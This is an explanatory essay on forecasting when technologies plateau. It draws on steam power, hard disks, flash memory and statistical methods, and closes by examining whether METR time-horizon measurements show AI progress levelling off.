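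Engineers could calculate a limit. The maximum efficiency of any engine that runs on heat is

1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with temperatures in kelvins. For steam at 540°C and a condenser at 30°C, the maximum is 63%. A real steam cycle takes in much of its heat at lower temperatures, which reduced the theoretical limit to about 48%. A few of the best stations reached 40%, or 83% of that limit. This is close to the share of yield potential at which farms tend to stop gaining.

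Hotter steam could still have improved efficiency, but raising the temperature from 540°C to 595°C increases the theoretical maximum by only about two percentage points. Gordon reports that a similar increase of 100°F between the 1950s and 1960s made corrosion about fifty times as severe. Stations needed expensive steels and more time out of service for repairs. Going from 33% to 36% efficiency would have cut fuel use by 8%, but these extra costs could easily cancel the saving.

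The industry responded by building larger units. Manufacturers had traditionally waited to see how one design performed before planning the next. After the Second World War, under pressure to meet demand, they began to plan each advance before they had experience with the last, an approach called "design by extrapolation". Experts in the 1950s and 1960s predicted that temperature, pressure and size would keep rising steadily.

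Larger units were also available for use less of the time. Between 1969 and 1980, availability averaged 83% for 100-megawatt units but only 63% for 900-megawatt units. At 63%, a utility has to recover construction costs from a quarter less electricity than at 83%. Utilities also kept ordering "supercritical" boilers, which operate at very high pressure. These made up 63% of new installations in 1970–1974, more than a decade after average efficiency had levelled off. After repeated maintenance problems, their share fell to 6% by 1981–1982.

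Utilities could overlook the plateau because other measures were still improving. Their output per hour of work rose 5.5% a year from 1963 to 1973, then only 1.2% a year over the next fifteen years. Hirsh argues that most managers did not recognize the technical problem or did not want to believe it. In *Fifteen years later* (2013), he attributes the stagnation to the behaviour of executives, engineers and manufacturers as well as to hardware.

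There were warnings, but some came too early. A 1955 engineering study expressed "every confidence" that better metals would make larger units economical. A participant in the discussion of it replied that "size has now outrun progress". He was right about the danger, but units kept getting larger for more than a decade before the problems became severe. A utility that had acted on his warning right away would have missed many useful improvements.

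The steam plateau was also a plateau in one component technology rather than in power generation as a whole. Hyman says in *A 10-Point Review of Electrical Technology* that most utility engineers failed to foresee how far gas turbines would develop. The best modern stations use the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, and turn more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity.

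Rising costs came before the plateau in steam efficiency, as rising fuel costs did before the plateau in airliner speed. Chipmaking machines also became far more expensive, but progress continued because, for most of that time, each machine produced so many more transistors that the cost per transistor fell. The cost of the next step is therefore a useful sign only when compared with what the step is worth to buyers. In power stations that value was limited, because even perfect efficiency could save no more than the cost of the wasted fuel.

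### Hard disks and the late successor

A hard disk stores data in tiny magnetic grains on a spinning platter. Its areal density is the number of bits per square inch. Engineers increased density for decades by making everything smaller, but very small grains lose their data. The average time before heat flips a grain's magnetic direction is roughly

t = t₀ · e^(E/k_BT)

where t₀ is about a billionth of a second, E is the energy needed to flip the grain, and k_BT is the thermal energy at temperature T. Weller and Doerner use this standard model to study the limit on density. If E is 40 times the thermal energy, a grain keeps its direction for about seven years. E is proportional to the grain's volume, so halving the volume reduces that time to half a second. Halving every dimension would quadruple the density but divide the volume by eight.

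In the mid-1990s Stanley Charap of Carnegie Mellon University calculated that this problem would begin at about 40 gigabits per square inch, according to the IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording*. Researchers then found ways to delay it to about 100. They also worked out that magnetizing the grains perpendicular to the disk's surface could extend the limit almost tenfold.

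The best forecast came from two IBM researchers, Thompson and Best, in *The future of magnetic data storage technology* (2000). They called earlier predictions of limits "dismal failures". The highest of the three they cited was 130 megabits per square inch, and the best drives of 2000 stored nearly a hundred times as much. They calculated that stronger magnetic materials, narrower tracks and better error correction might raise density to between 100 and 200 gigabits per square inch. Perpendicular recording might multiply that by two to four, to between 200 and 800. They expected fundamental problems within ten years, and a substantial slowdown between 10 and 100 times the density of the time.

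The table combines their figure for 2000 with later IBM figures reported in *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components* (Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn, 2017) and *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026).

| Year | Highest density in products (gigabits per square inch) | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | About 10 | |
| 2008 | 380 | 58% |
| 2011 | 750 | 25% |
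| 2016 | 1,100 | 8% |
| 2025 | 2,130 | 8% |

Growth slowed sharply once density reached about 75 times its level in the year 2000, almost exactly when Thompson and Best expected. They also correctly forecast that progress would slow rather than stop completely.

Others missed the slowdown as it was starting. In 2009 Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the drive maker Seagate, and his student Chang Soo Kim calculated that, if progress continued at its current pace, by 2020 a small drive would hold more than 14 terabytes and cost about $40, or under $3 per terabyte (PhysOrg, *What Comes After Hard Drives?*, 2009). In 2025 the average price was still about $15 per terabyte. In 2012 the analyst firm IHS forecast that hard drive density would grow by 19% a year from 2011 to 2016 (Eddy, *Video, Audio Storage Requirements to Boost Hard Drive Density*, 2012). That was less than half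 the historical rate but more than twice the actual one.

Floods in Thailand in 2011 made the change harder to recognize. They damaged disk factories and raised prices, so many people expected the old rate of progress to return once production recovered. David Rosenthal, who writes about digital storage, had already predicted a significant slowdown before the floods. In *Dr. Pangloss and the Road-Maps* (2013), he warned that manufacturers' plans had often been too optimistic.

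The optimism was largely about the successor, heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR). Its magnetic grains hold their direction too firmly for an ordinary head to flip, so a laser heats each spot for about a nanosecond while the head writes to it. A 2008 Seagate plan showed the change starting in about 2009. In 2013 the company expected to ship HAMR drives in 2014, and in 2016 it expected to ship them in 2017, as DSHR's Blog (2016) noted. They arrived in 2023, according to the Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives*.

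The principle had worked in the laboratory long before then. IEEE Spectrum's *Lasers vs. Microwaves* describes a 2012 demonstration for investors, to which Seagate sent an engineer with ten drives in case some failed. The drives lasted about ten hours on average because the gold part that focused the heat kept melting. By 2019 companies had spent more than $2 billion on HAMR, by one estimate. Delays continued after the first products. Seagate had planned 50-terabyte drives for 2026, but by July of that year it expected customers to begin testing them in 2027, according to *Seagate to start qualifying record-setting 50TB HDDs in 2027* (Shilov, 2026).

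A working laboratory version was therefore not enough to keep density growing at its old rate. It might have been more useful to ask whether a prototype could run for years and whether factories could make it cheaply. Even a successor in service may not help, since Concorde flew for 27 years without making other airliners faster. The lack of a successor can also give a false alarm. X-ray lithography was never ready to replace optical lithography, but lens makers could still improve the existing machines. The lack of a successor seems most worrying when the current technology has also run out of room for improvement, as perpendicular recording nearly had by the early 2010s.

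### Designers turning to other goals

Engineers may know that an approach is nearing its limits before outsiders do, and what they choose to work on can reveal it. After growth in disk density slowed, manufacturers put more platters in each drive. Fontana and colleagues report that manufacturers raised capacity from 4 to 10 terabytes by going from four platters to seven or eight. Intel turned from faster clocks to more processing cores, and power-station designers turned from hotter steam to larger units.

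In these cases the change came too late to give much warning. Intel changed course only a month before its clock speeds stalled. The move to hotter steam was mostly complete by 1957, about when efficiency levelled off. A change of goals can also cause a plateau, as Christensen suggested for disk components, so such a change does not prove the old goal was out of reach.

Flash memory behaved similarly but kept improving. Kryder and Kim expected technical limits to stop it from scaling before 2020. Manufacturers ran out of room to shrink its storage cells, but they began stacking the cells in layers. From 2012 to 2025, its density grew by 31% a year, against 8.5% for hard disks. By 2025, it stored almost nine times as many bits per square inch as hard disks.

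Adding layers to flash memory worked better than adding platters to hard drives because manufacturers could form many layers of cells in a single step. Each extra platter needs its own heads and recording surfaces, so the cost rises with capacity. A forecaster who sees designers switch to a new approach therefore needs to check whether it still improves the original measure, and at what cost.

### Statistical warning signs

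Some warning methods use patterns in fluctuations and do not require knowing what will cause a change. The best known relies on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. For example, a lake about to turn from clear to murky may take longer to clear after each storm.

Suppose that a fraction φ of each month's departure from normal remains the next month, and that random shocks with variance σ² keep disturbing the system. The variance of the departures is then

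σ² / (1 − φ²)

As recovery slows, φ rises towards 1. If it goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.3σ² to 5.3σ², and each reading becomes more like the one before. Ecologists and climate scientists look for both changes together. The method has a clear mechanism, which is that the state the system used to return to is becoming less stable, but it can fail if the system is pushed too quickly or if one large shock tips it over.

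A technology on a logistic curve recovers from small departures from the curve faster as it nears the plateau, which is the opposite of critical slowing down. The ceiling is a stable state, and it does not become less stable as the technology approaches it. A small percentage departure shrinks at the rate k·y/L, where k is the growth rate, y is the current level and L is the ceiling. If k is 0.5 a year, half of the departure disappears in 14 years when the level is at 10% of the ceiling, in 2.8 years at half the ceiling, and in 1.4 years near the top.

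A forecaster could look for faster recovery instead, but would have very little data. At that growth rate, a technology goes from 10% of its ceiling to half of it in under five years, which gives only four or five yearly readings. Many technology series also contain only record values, which can't fall after a bad year, so they have no ordinary fluctuations to study. Crop yields fluctuate mostly because of the weather, and their recovery from a drought depends more on the next season's rain than on how close they are to their ceiling.

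## What works better than fitting a curve?

Tsai and colleagues note in their review that forecasters have not agreed on a best method for extending trends in technology. Glavackij and colleagues found no direct comparison of S-curves with other methods, so they made one. Using an online archive of scientific papers, they forecast the number of new papers in different technical fields with both fitted S-curves and ARIMA, a standard family of statistical models that project recent changes forward without assuming a ceiling. The two were about equally accurate for most technologies, but for a minority of emerging ones the S-curves' percentage error rose about a hundredfold. Although counts of papers don't measure a technology's performance, the S-curves' large errors came on emerging technologies, where forecasts are most useful.

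Instead of fitting a single curve, a forecaster can extend the trend with a realistic range of error, reason from the trend's age, model what drives it, or weigh several possible ceilings.

### Extending the trend with a range of error

Farmer and Lafond assume no ceiling at all. They take the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, and treat it as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

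Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative when costs are falling. The random shock n(t) has a typical size of K. Each shock is permanent, so a bad year raises the starting point for every later year. If a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes, the typical error of a forecast τ years ahead is about

K · √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from shocks that build up over time. The second comes from a small error in the estimated drift, whose effect on the forecast grows every year.

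| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 yearly changes | Typical error with 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 K | 1.0 K |
| 5 | 3.2 K | 2.6 K |
| 10 | 5.5 K | 4.0 K |
| 20 | 10.0 K | 6.7 K |

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. For each possible starting year, they ignored all later data, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the forecast span much as the formula predicts, but they were larger overall because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Once they allowed for these runs, the range of errors matched the model closely. However, they set the strength of the runs in the model to fit the same errors, so that part of the test was not independent.

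The method can therefore be far off, but it gives a good idea of its likely error. Expert forecasts rarely come with a tested range, and for decades forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in the price of solar panels. The price had fallen by about 10% a year, to $0.82 per watt in 2013. Extending that trend gives about 15 cents in 2030, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to just over a dollar. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. Over ten years instead of 17, the same formula gives about 8%. A planner can use these percentages as rough estimates of the chance that progress will stall.

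These estimates are probably too low, because nothing in the model can end a trend. Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks in trends, but some of their technologies had them, so the measured errors include the effects of those breaks. In forecasts more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, as it would be if some trends were flattening, but few series were long enough to test this. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, those whose costs showed no clear fall over the whole record. A technology that improved for a while and then stalled was more likely to be dropped.

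### Reasoning from age alone

Under Lindy's law, a thing will probably last about as long again as it already has. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) traces the name to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who took it from an anecdote about comedians' careers and a deli called Lindy's. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott developed a similar argument when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969. He predicted that it would stand for between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

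Suppose that a trend has lasted T years and will last N years in total. If a forecaster comes across it at a random moment, the fraction already over, T/N, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The trend ends within s more years if N is less than T + s, which means that T/N is greater than T/(T + s). The probability of that is 1 − T/(T + s), so

P(ends within s more years) = s / (T + s)

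When s equals T, the probability is one half.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander applied this rule to AI in May 2026. He counted from 2019, usually given as the start of the "scaling era", in which developers have improved AI mainly by making models larger. The trend was then seven years old, so the rule gave it a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two years. He acknowledged that 2019 was somewhat arbitrary, and other starting dates give very different answers.

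| Start | What began | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | 16 years | 11% |
| 2017 | The transformer, the design behind today's language models | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | The "scaling era" | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024 | Models that reason at length before answering | 2 years | 50% |

The rule offers no way to choose between these dates. That depends on whether the forecaster is asking about one technique or about AI as a whole, which is the same distinction as between a component curve and an overall trend. The rule's range is also very wide. For a seven-year-old trend, the 95% range for its remaining life is about two months to 273 years.

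A week later, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander used the same rule to estimate when AI's next big breakthrough would come. The transformer was nine years old, so he expected an equally important invention in about nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. He then argued that it would probably come sooner, because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly. The adjustment is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of how research works, which the rule leaves out.

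The physicist Carlton Caves attacked the rule for ignoring such knowledge. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) describes a bet he offered Gott in 1999 on six dogs, all more than ten years old. Caves would pay $2,000 for each dog that lived to twice its current age, and Gott would pay $1,000 for each one that didn't. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of doubling its age, so Gott could expect to make $3,000. Gott declined, saying the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the department's full list of 24. All six dogs had died by 2008, and none had doubled its age.

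Gott's rule predicts how long something will last from its current age, and its derivation leaves out whatever else the forecaster knows. Half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives, but a fourteen-year-old dog probably isn't, because dogs rarely live to twenty-eight. Caves concludes that the rule is a good guide only when a forecaster can't identify any relevant time scale. For a technology, such time scales might include how long a factory takes to build or how soon a material will run out.

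The rule has nevertheless done well in Gott's own tests. On the day he published it in 1993, 44 plays were running on and off Broadway. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% ranges. Of 313 world leaders in power that day, about 94% left office within the ranges for them. But Ord shows that such guesses are too high as often as they are too low, whatever the pattern of lifespans, as long as the guesses cover every age. The errors balance even for human beings, although the rule predicts a few more days of life for a newborn and another 90 years for a 90-year-old.

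*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* tests the rule on an obsolete technology, the wheeled huts in which Victorian bathers changed and rolled into the sea. The huts lasted about 185 years, and doubling their age at the time would have predicted their total lifespan to within 25% for only about a quarter of those years. The same is true of anything with a definite lifespan, because doubling the age is that accurate only while the age is between 37.5% and 62.5% of the total.

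A trend's age is informative when its risk of ending is the same each year but unknown, because long survival is then evidence that the risk is low. Ord points out that age adds nothing if the risk is already known. For example, if the 20-year average from AI Impacts' series meant a steady risk of 5% a year, any trend would have about a 10% chance of ending within two years, whenever it began. Estimating the risk this way avoids the arbitrary starting date, but it relies on a small and possibly unusual set of technologies.

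Alexander recommends Lindy's law only for "conditions of true ignorance", and says that understanding the process is better. He is mainly arguing against people who say AI will level off soon but offer no model of why. Lindy's law is a fair reply to them, because someone who knows nothing has no grounds for choosing this year over a later one. But few forecasters are that ignorant. Alexander notes that forecasters know what data centres cost and how they work.

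Even a crude model of the process can greatly improve a forecast. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won baseball's World Series for a century, and Gott's rule gave them an even chance of failing for another 99 years. Caves calculated that the probability of such a long wait was 3.5% if all 30 clubs had the same chance each year, and the Cubs won in 2016.

### Modelling what drives the trend

To model a trend, a forecaster lists the inputs that progress needs, estimates how much of each is available, and calculates which will run out first. If use of an input doubles every d years and its supply is fixed, the time left is

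d · log₂(supply / current use)

Suppose a technology's need for materials and power doubles every two years, and it now uses 5% of the world's supply of a rare metal and 1% of the available electricity. It would need all the metal in 8.6 years and all the electricity in 13.3, so the metal is the first limit. Now suppose engineers find a design that needs only a tenth as much metal. The metal would last 15.3 years, and electricity would become the first limit. The new design would therefore delay the slowdown by less than five years, even though it makes the metal last almost seven years longer.

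The estimate of supply can be rough if growth is fast. A tenfold error changes the date by 3.3 doublings, which is less than seven years here. For something that doubles every 70 years, the same error would be more than two centuries. Prices tend to rise before an input runs out, so the calculation gives the latest date at which growth can continue unchanged, and a slowdown may well come earlier.

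Reasoning of this kind produced some of the best forecasts in the earlier cases, such as Moore's in 1975 and Thompson and Best's for hard disks. It also produced several ceilings that proved too low, including the early limits for lithography, Hubbert's total for American oil and Dublin's maximum life expectancy. Each of these left out an advance that later raised the ceiling, whereas Thompson and Best allowed for perpendicular recording before it was in use. This pattern comes from a handful of famous cases and is easier to see afterwards, but it suggests that a forecaster should spend at least as much time looking for ways around a limit as calculating it.

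A detailed model can also contain simple mistakes. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, relied partly on a model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. Two critics found errors and weaknesses in that model. According to AI Futures Notes' *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, correcting them moved one forecaster's median date from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered his probability that AI would reach that level by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. This model forecast when a capability would arrive, but a model of when progress will level off could contain similar mistakes. The critics could find the mistakes because the model's makers had set out their assumptions.

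### Weighing several ceilings

Early data can't determine the ceiling, so a forecaster needs other information about it. Sandberg and colleagues suggest several ways to bring this in, the best of which is to get the ceiling from a separate source. In a simple epidemic model where everyone mixes at random, for example, infections stop growing once a share 1 − 1/R₀ of the population is immune, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R₀ is 3, that share is two thirds. But R₀ is hardest to estimate early in an epidemic, when the forecast would be most valuable.

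If no separate estimate exists, they advise treating a fitted ceiling as a minimum when the forces that slow growth strengthen steadily or late. If those forces act strongly from the beginning, the fitted ceiling is more likely to be a maximum. A forecaster therefore needs some idea of what will slow the technology down, even to tell whether the fitted ceiling is too low or too high.

They also tested whether knowing the growth rate in advance helps. They simulated five noisy readings from the first half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. But the estimates varied more when the rate was known, so the typical error of a single forecast was nearly 0.2 in both cases. The test was also generous, because it started by assuming that any ceiling between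 0 and 2 was equally likely. The average of that range is 1, so choosing the average and ignoring the readings would have given the correct ceiling.

The starting assumption, or prior, can therefore matter more than the data. A more open approach is to choose several possible ceilings, give each a probability, and update the probabilities as readings arrive. Suppose a technology starts at level 1 and follows a logistic curve with a known growth rate of 0.5. Two forecasters consider ceilings of 100, 1,000 and 10,000. In year 8 they get a reading of 50, with a typical error of 10%.

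| Ceiling | Level expected in year 8 | Pessimist before | Pessimist after | Optimist before | Optimist after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.5 | 60% | 0.5% | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 51.8 | 30% | 79% | 30% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 54.3 | 10% | 20% | 60% | 60% |

Each forecaster multiplies the old probability of each ceiling by how well that ceiling predicted the reading, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The reading almost rules out the lowest ceiling for both, but it hardly helps them choose between the other two. The pessimist still gives the highest ceiling a 20% chance and the optimist 60%, almost entirely because of what they believed beforehand. Writing down these beliefs shows that more readings from the same part of the curve won't settle the disagreement. They would do better to argue about what might stop the technology at 1,000.

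Forecasters who claim no prior belief still make a prediction, and it depends on what they claim not to know. Sandberg and colleagues point out that someone who treats ceilings of every scale as equally plausible will expect the ceiling to be about twice the current level. For a technology that has doubled every year for ten years, that means about one more doubling. Someone who instead claims not to know how long the growth will last would use Lindy's law and expect another ten, which gives a final level about 500 times higher. Sandberg and colleagues think the guess based on the ceiling is the worse of the two, because it places the technology at the halfway point of an S-curve, which passes quickly compared with the time spent near the bottom or the top.

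The same approach works for different curve shapes. Meade and Islam had more success averaging several models than choosing one. Farmer and Lafond tested their random walk on thousands of past forecasts, but nobody seems to have done the same for weighted ceilings.

### Writing a forecast that people can use

These methods work best together. The random walk gives a range for the next few years, a model of the process gives a reason to expect something different, and the weights show how confident the forecaster is in that reason. Without such a model, the forecaster can fall back on Lindy's law.

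A usable forecast also needs more than a measure, a level and a date. The table shows what a forecaster could have written in 2000 using Thompson and Best's analysis of hard disks. The probability and thresholds are invented for illustration.

| Part of the forecast | Example |
|---|---|
| Measure | Highest density of any hard disk on sale |
| Level | Average growth below 20% a year |
| Dates | 2011 to 2016 |
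| Probability | 70% |
| Cause | Heat erases data stored in very small magnetic grains |
| Substitutes already counted | Perpendicular recording, stronger magnetic materials, better error correction |
| What would change the forecast | Mass production, before 2011, of drives that can write to more stable grains |

Density grew by about 8% a year in those years, so this forecast would have been correct. Readers would also have known from the last row what to watch for, and could have raised the probability each time heat-assisted recording was delayed.

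A planner can use the probability to decide what to do. If a plateau would cost a company $50 million and a $10 million precaution would prevent the loss, the precaution is worth buying when the chance of a plateau is above 20%. Stating probabilities also makes forecasters accountable, though only over many forecasts, since plateaus given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. For that check to be fair, forecasters would have to record their low probabilities too, or a plateau they thought unlikely would never count against them.

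## Do measurements of AI show progress levelling off?

As of December 2026, the main measurements of AI show no levelling off. Some test scores have flattened near 100%, but that would happen whether or not AI was still improving. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, declared the tier saturated.

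Scores in the middle of the range are hard to interpret too. A model that solves half of FrontierMath's 300 problems is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out that the scores only rank the two models. To look for a plateau in AI itself, researchers need a measure with no built-in maximum.

### How METR measures time horizons

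The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed rating a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, not the model.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then tries every task about six times, and a program marks the results. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

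log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. Its odds are even on a two-hour task, 1 to 2 (33%) on a four-hour task and 4 to 1 (80%) on a half-hour task, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

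That curve is logistic, but it describes a single model's results on tasks of different lengths, so it doesn't show whether progress is slowing. METR measures the trend by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth. In the original study, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the fitted line had an r² of 0.98.

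METR doesn't fit an S-curve to the trend because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because early data would give an unreliable estimate of the ceiling.

### A ceiling of about three hours

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid, or S-curve, to data on the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point is on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

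The curve's ceiling is twice its level on that date. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a horizon of 92 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The curve must therefore level off at a little over three hours.

METR had already measured a longer horizon in December 2025, when it added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on Ge and colleagues' paper, it added Claude Opus 4.6 at about twelve hours. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even its lower end was well above the sigmoid's ceiling.

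The old exponential trend also underestimated the next models. Starting from GPT-5 and doubling every seven months, it gives about four hours for February 2026. The sigmoid, however, had an upper limit below those models' results.

The sigmoid had looked so much better on past data because Ge and colleagues measured the difference between the curve and each horizon in units of time, then squared it, so models with long horizons counted far more than models with short ones. The table shows the effect for four of the 15 models if a curve is wrong by 20% for each.

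| Model | Time horizon (minutes) | Error (minutes) | Share of squared error | Share if measured in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 0.8 | Under 0.1% | 25% |
| o3 | 92 | 18.4 | 22% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 110 | 22.0 | 31% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 137 | 27.4 | 48% | 25% |

The same percentage error counts almost 1,200 times as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-4. A curve chosen to minimize this total will closely fit the last few models, and the first several years will have little effect on it. Over a period as short as 2025, a steep rise can look much like a straight line, and the middle of a sigmoid is almost straight.

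METR fitted its exponential by minimizing errors in the logarithm, so a 20% miss counts the same for every model. The curve with an error of 27 was fitted to minimize the error being compared, while METR's exponential, with an error of 340, was not. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. Their own results show how much the fitting method matters. One of their more complicated models includes METR's exponential as a special case, so it could have matched the 340, but its error was 2,875 because they fitted it to the outcomes of individual tasks instead.

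The inflection point fell only five months before the last model in the data, which also fits the pattern Sandberg and colleagues found in their simulations.

Ge and colleagues said that their goal was "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile. They called continued exponential growth plausible. They had a point about fragility, since a fit with an r² of 0.98 can't rule out a ceiling above the measured values.

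### Base models and reasoning

Their second model gives a reason to expect a plateau. It treats a time horizon as the product of two abilities:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base term covers what a model learns before developers train it to reason at length, and the reasoning term is zero for models without that training. Each term follows its own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Ge and colleagues estimated that base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning ability would pass its own in June 2026.

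When the horizon is the product of several abilities, a new ability can keep it growing quickly while an old one levels off. For example, if base ability stops improving but the reasoning factor triples, the horizon still triples. Ge and colleagues proved that a simplified version, a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints, grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each component levels off, and stops growing after the last one has levelled off.

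They acknowledge that the multiplication is an assumption, and they estimated both curves from only 15 AI models. But the model does identify a condition for continued growth, which is another advance as large as reasoning. Its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so its predicted plateau could not be tested before then.

### Four trends that fit equally well

In the same month, Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's data in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), using a Bayesian method borrowed from exam marking that estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. Moss then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. The table gives the average dates at which each shape reaches 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years.

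| Shape | Growth of the time horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | Faster than exponential | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | Faster or slower than exponential | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

All four curves fitted the data about equally well, so the data ruled out neither a plateau nor growth that accelerates without limit. Moss found one hint against slowing. The power law allowed growth either faster or slower than exponential, and the data gave no support to the slower version.

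A METR researcher replied that including models from before 2024 would support the straight line or something slightly faster. Moss added them, but the four shapes still fit the data too similarly to tell apart.

Moss also argued that METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too long, because some tasks are much harder than others of the same length and lower the average success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had reported 15 minutes and Moss got less than one minute. METR's researchers answered that their method already captures most of this effect, and Moss withdrew part of his account of it. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken poor estimates of human times for real differences in difficulty, since people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks.

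This dispute matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to delegate to an AI, but much less to whether progress is levelling off. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human times in several ways. He found that a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. He could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to harder tasks, a bias that could also change the slope.

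### Has progress sped up?

Most of the evidence points to faster growth since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Moss's exponential version gave a similar 4.3 months for the newer data.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of AI progress, including METR's time horizon and Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks. It fitted each candidate curve to early data and scored its predictions for the following six months, which is a much better test than how well the curve fits past data. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. The best description used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep.

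None of Epoch's eight curves was an S-curve, so the study couldn't have found a ceiling. One allowed the trend to bend at a single point, so it could have detected a slowdown. The three measures that accelerated also rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Developers can check answers in these fields automatically, which makes it easier to train models by rewarding correct answers. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

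Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suspects that some of the acceleration comes from the tests. He notes that METR combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate good models from bad ones more sharply, a steady rise in ability will appear to speed up when models move from the first set to the second. METR's trend bends at about that point. Epoch's index could have a similar flaw, because many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared just as reasoning models did. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and his explanation fits the bend in 2024 better than it fits later accelerations.

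He also questions whether hours are a sensible unit of ability. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6, a larger gain in minutes than all earlier progress in AI combined. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points in the raw score, so exponential growth in minutes appears as a straight line in the raw score.

Anthropic's models may be improving faster still. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it concluded that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate, because METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found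 most informative. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### The test runs out of hard tasks

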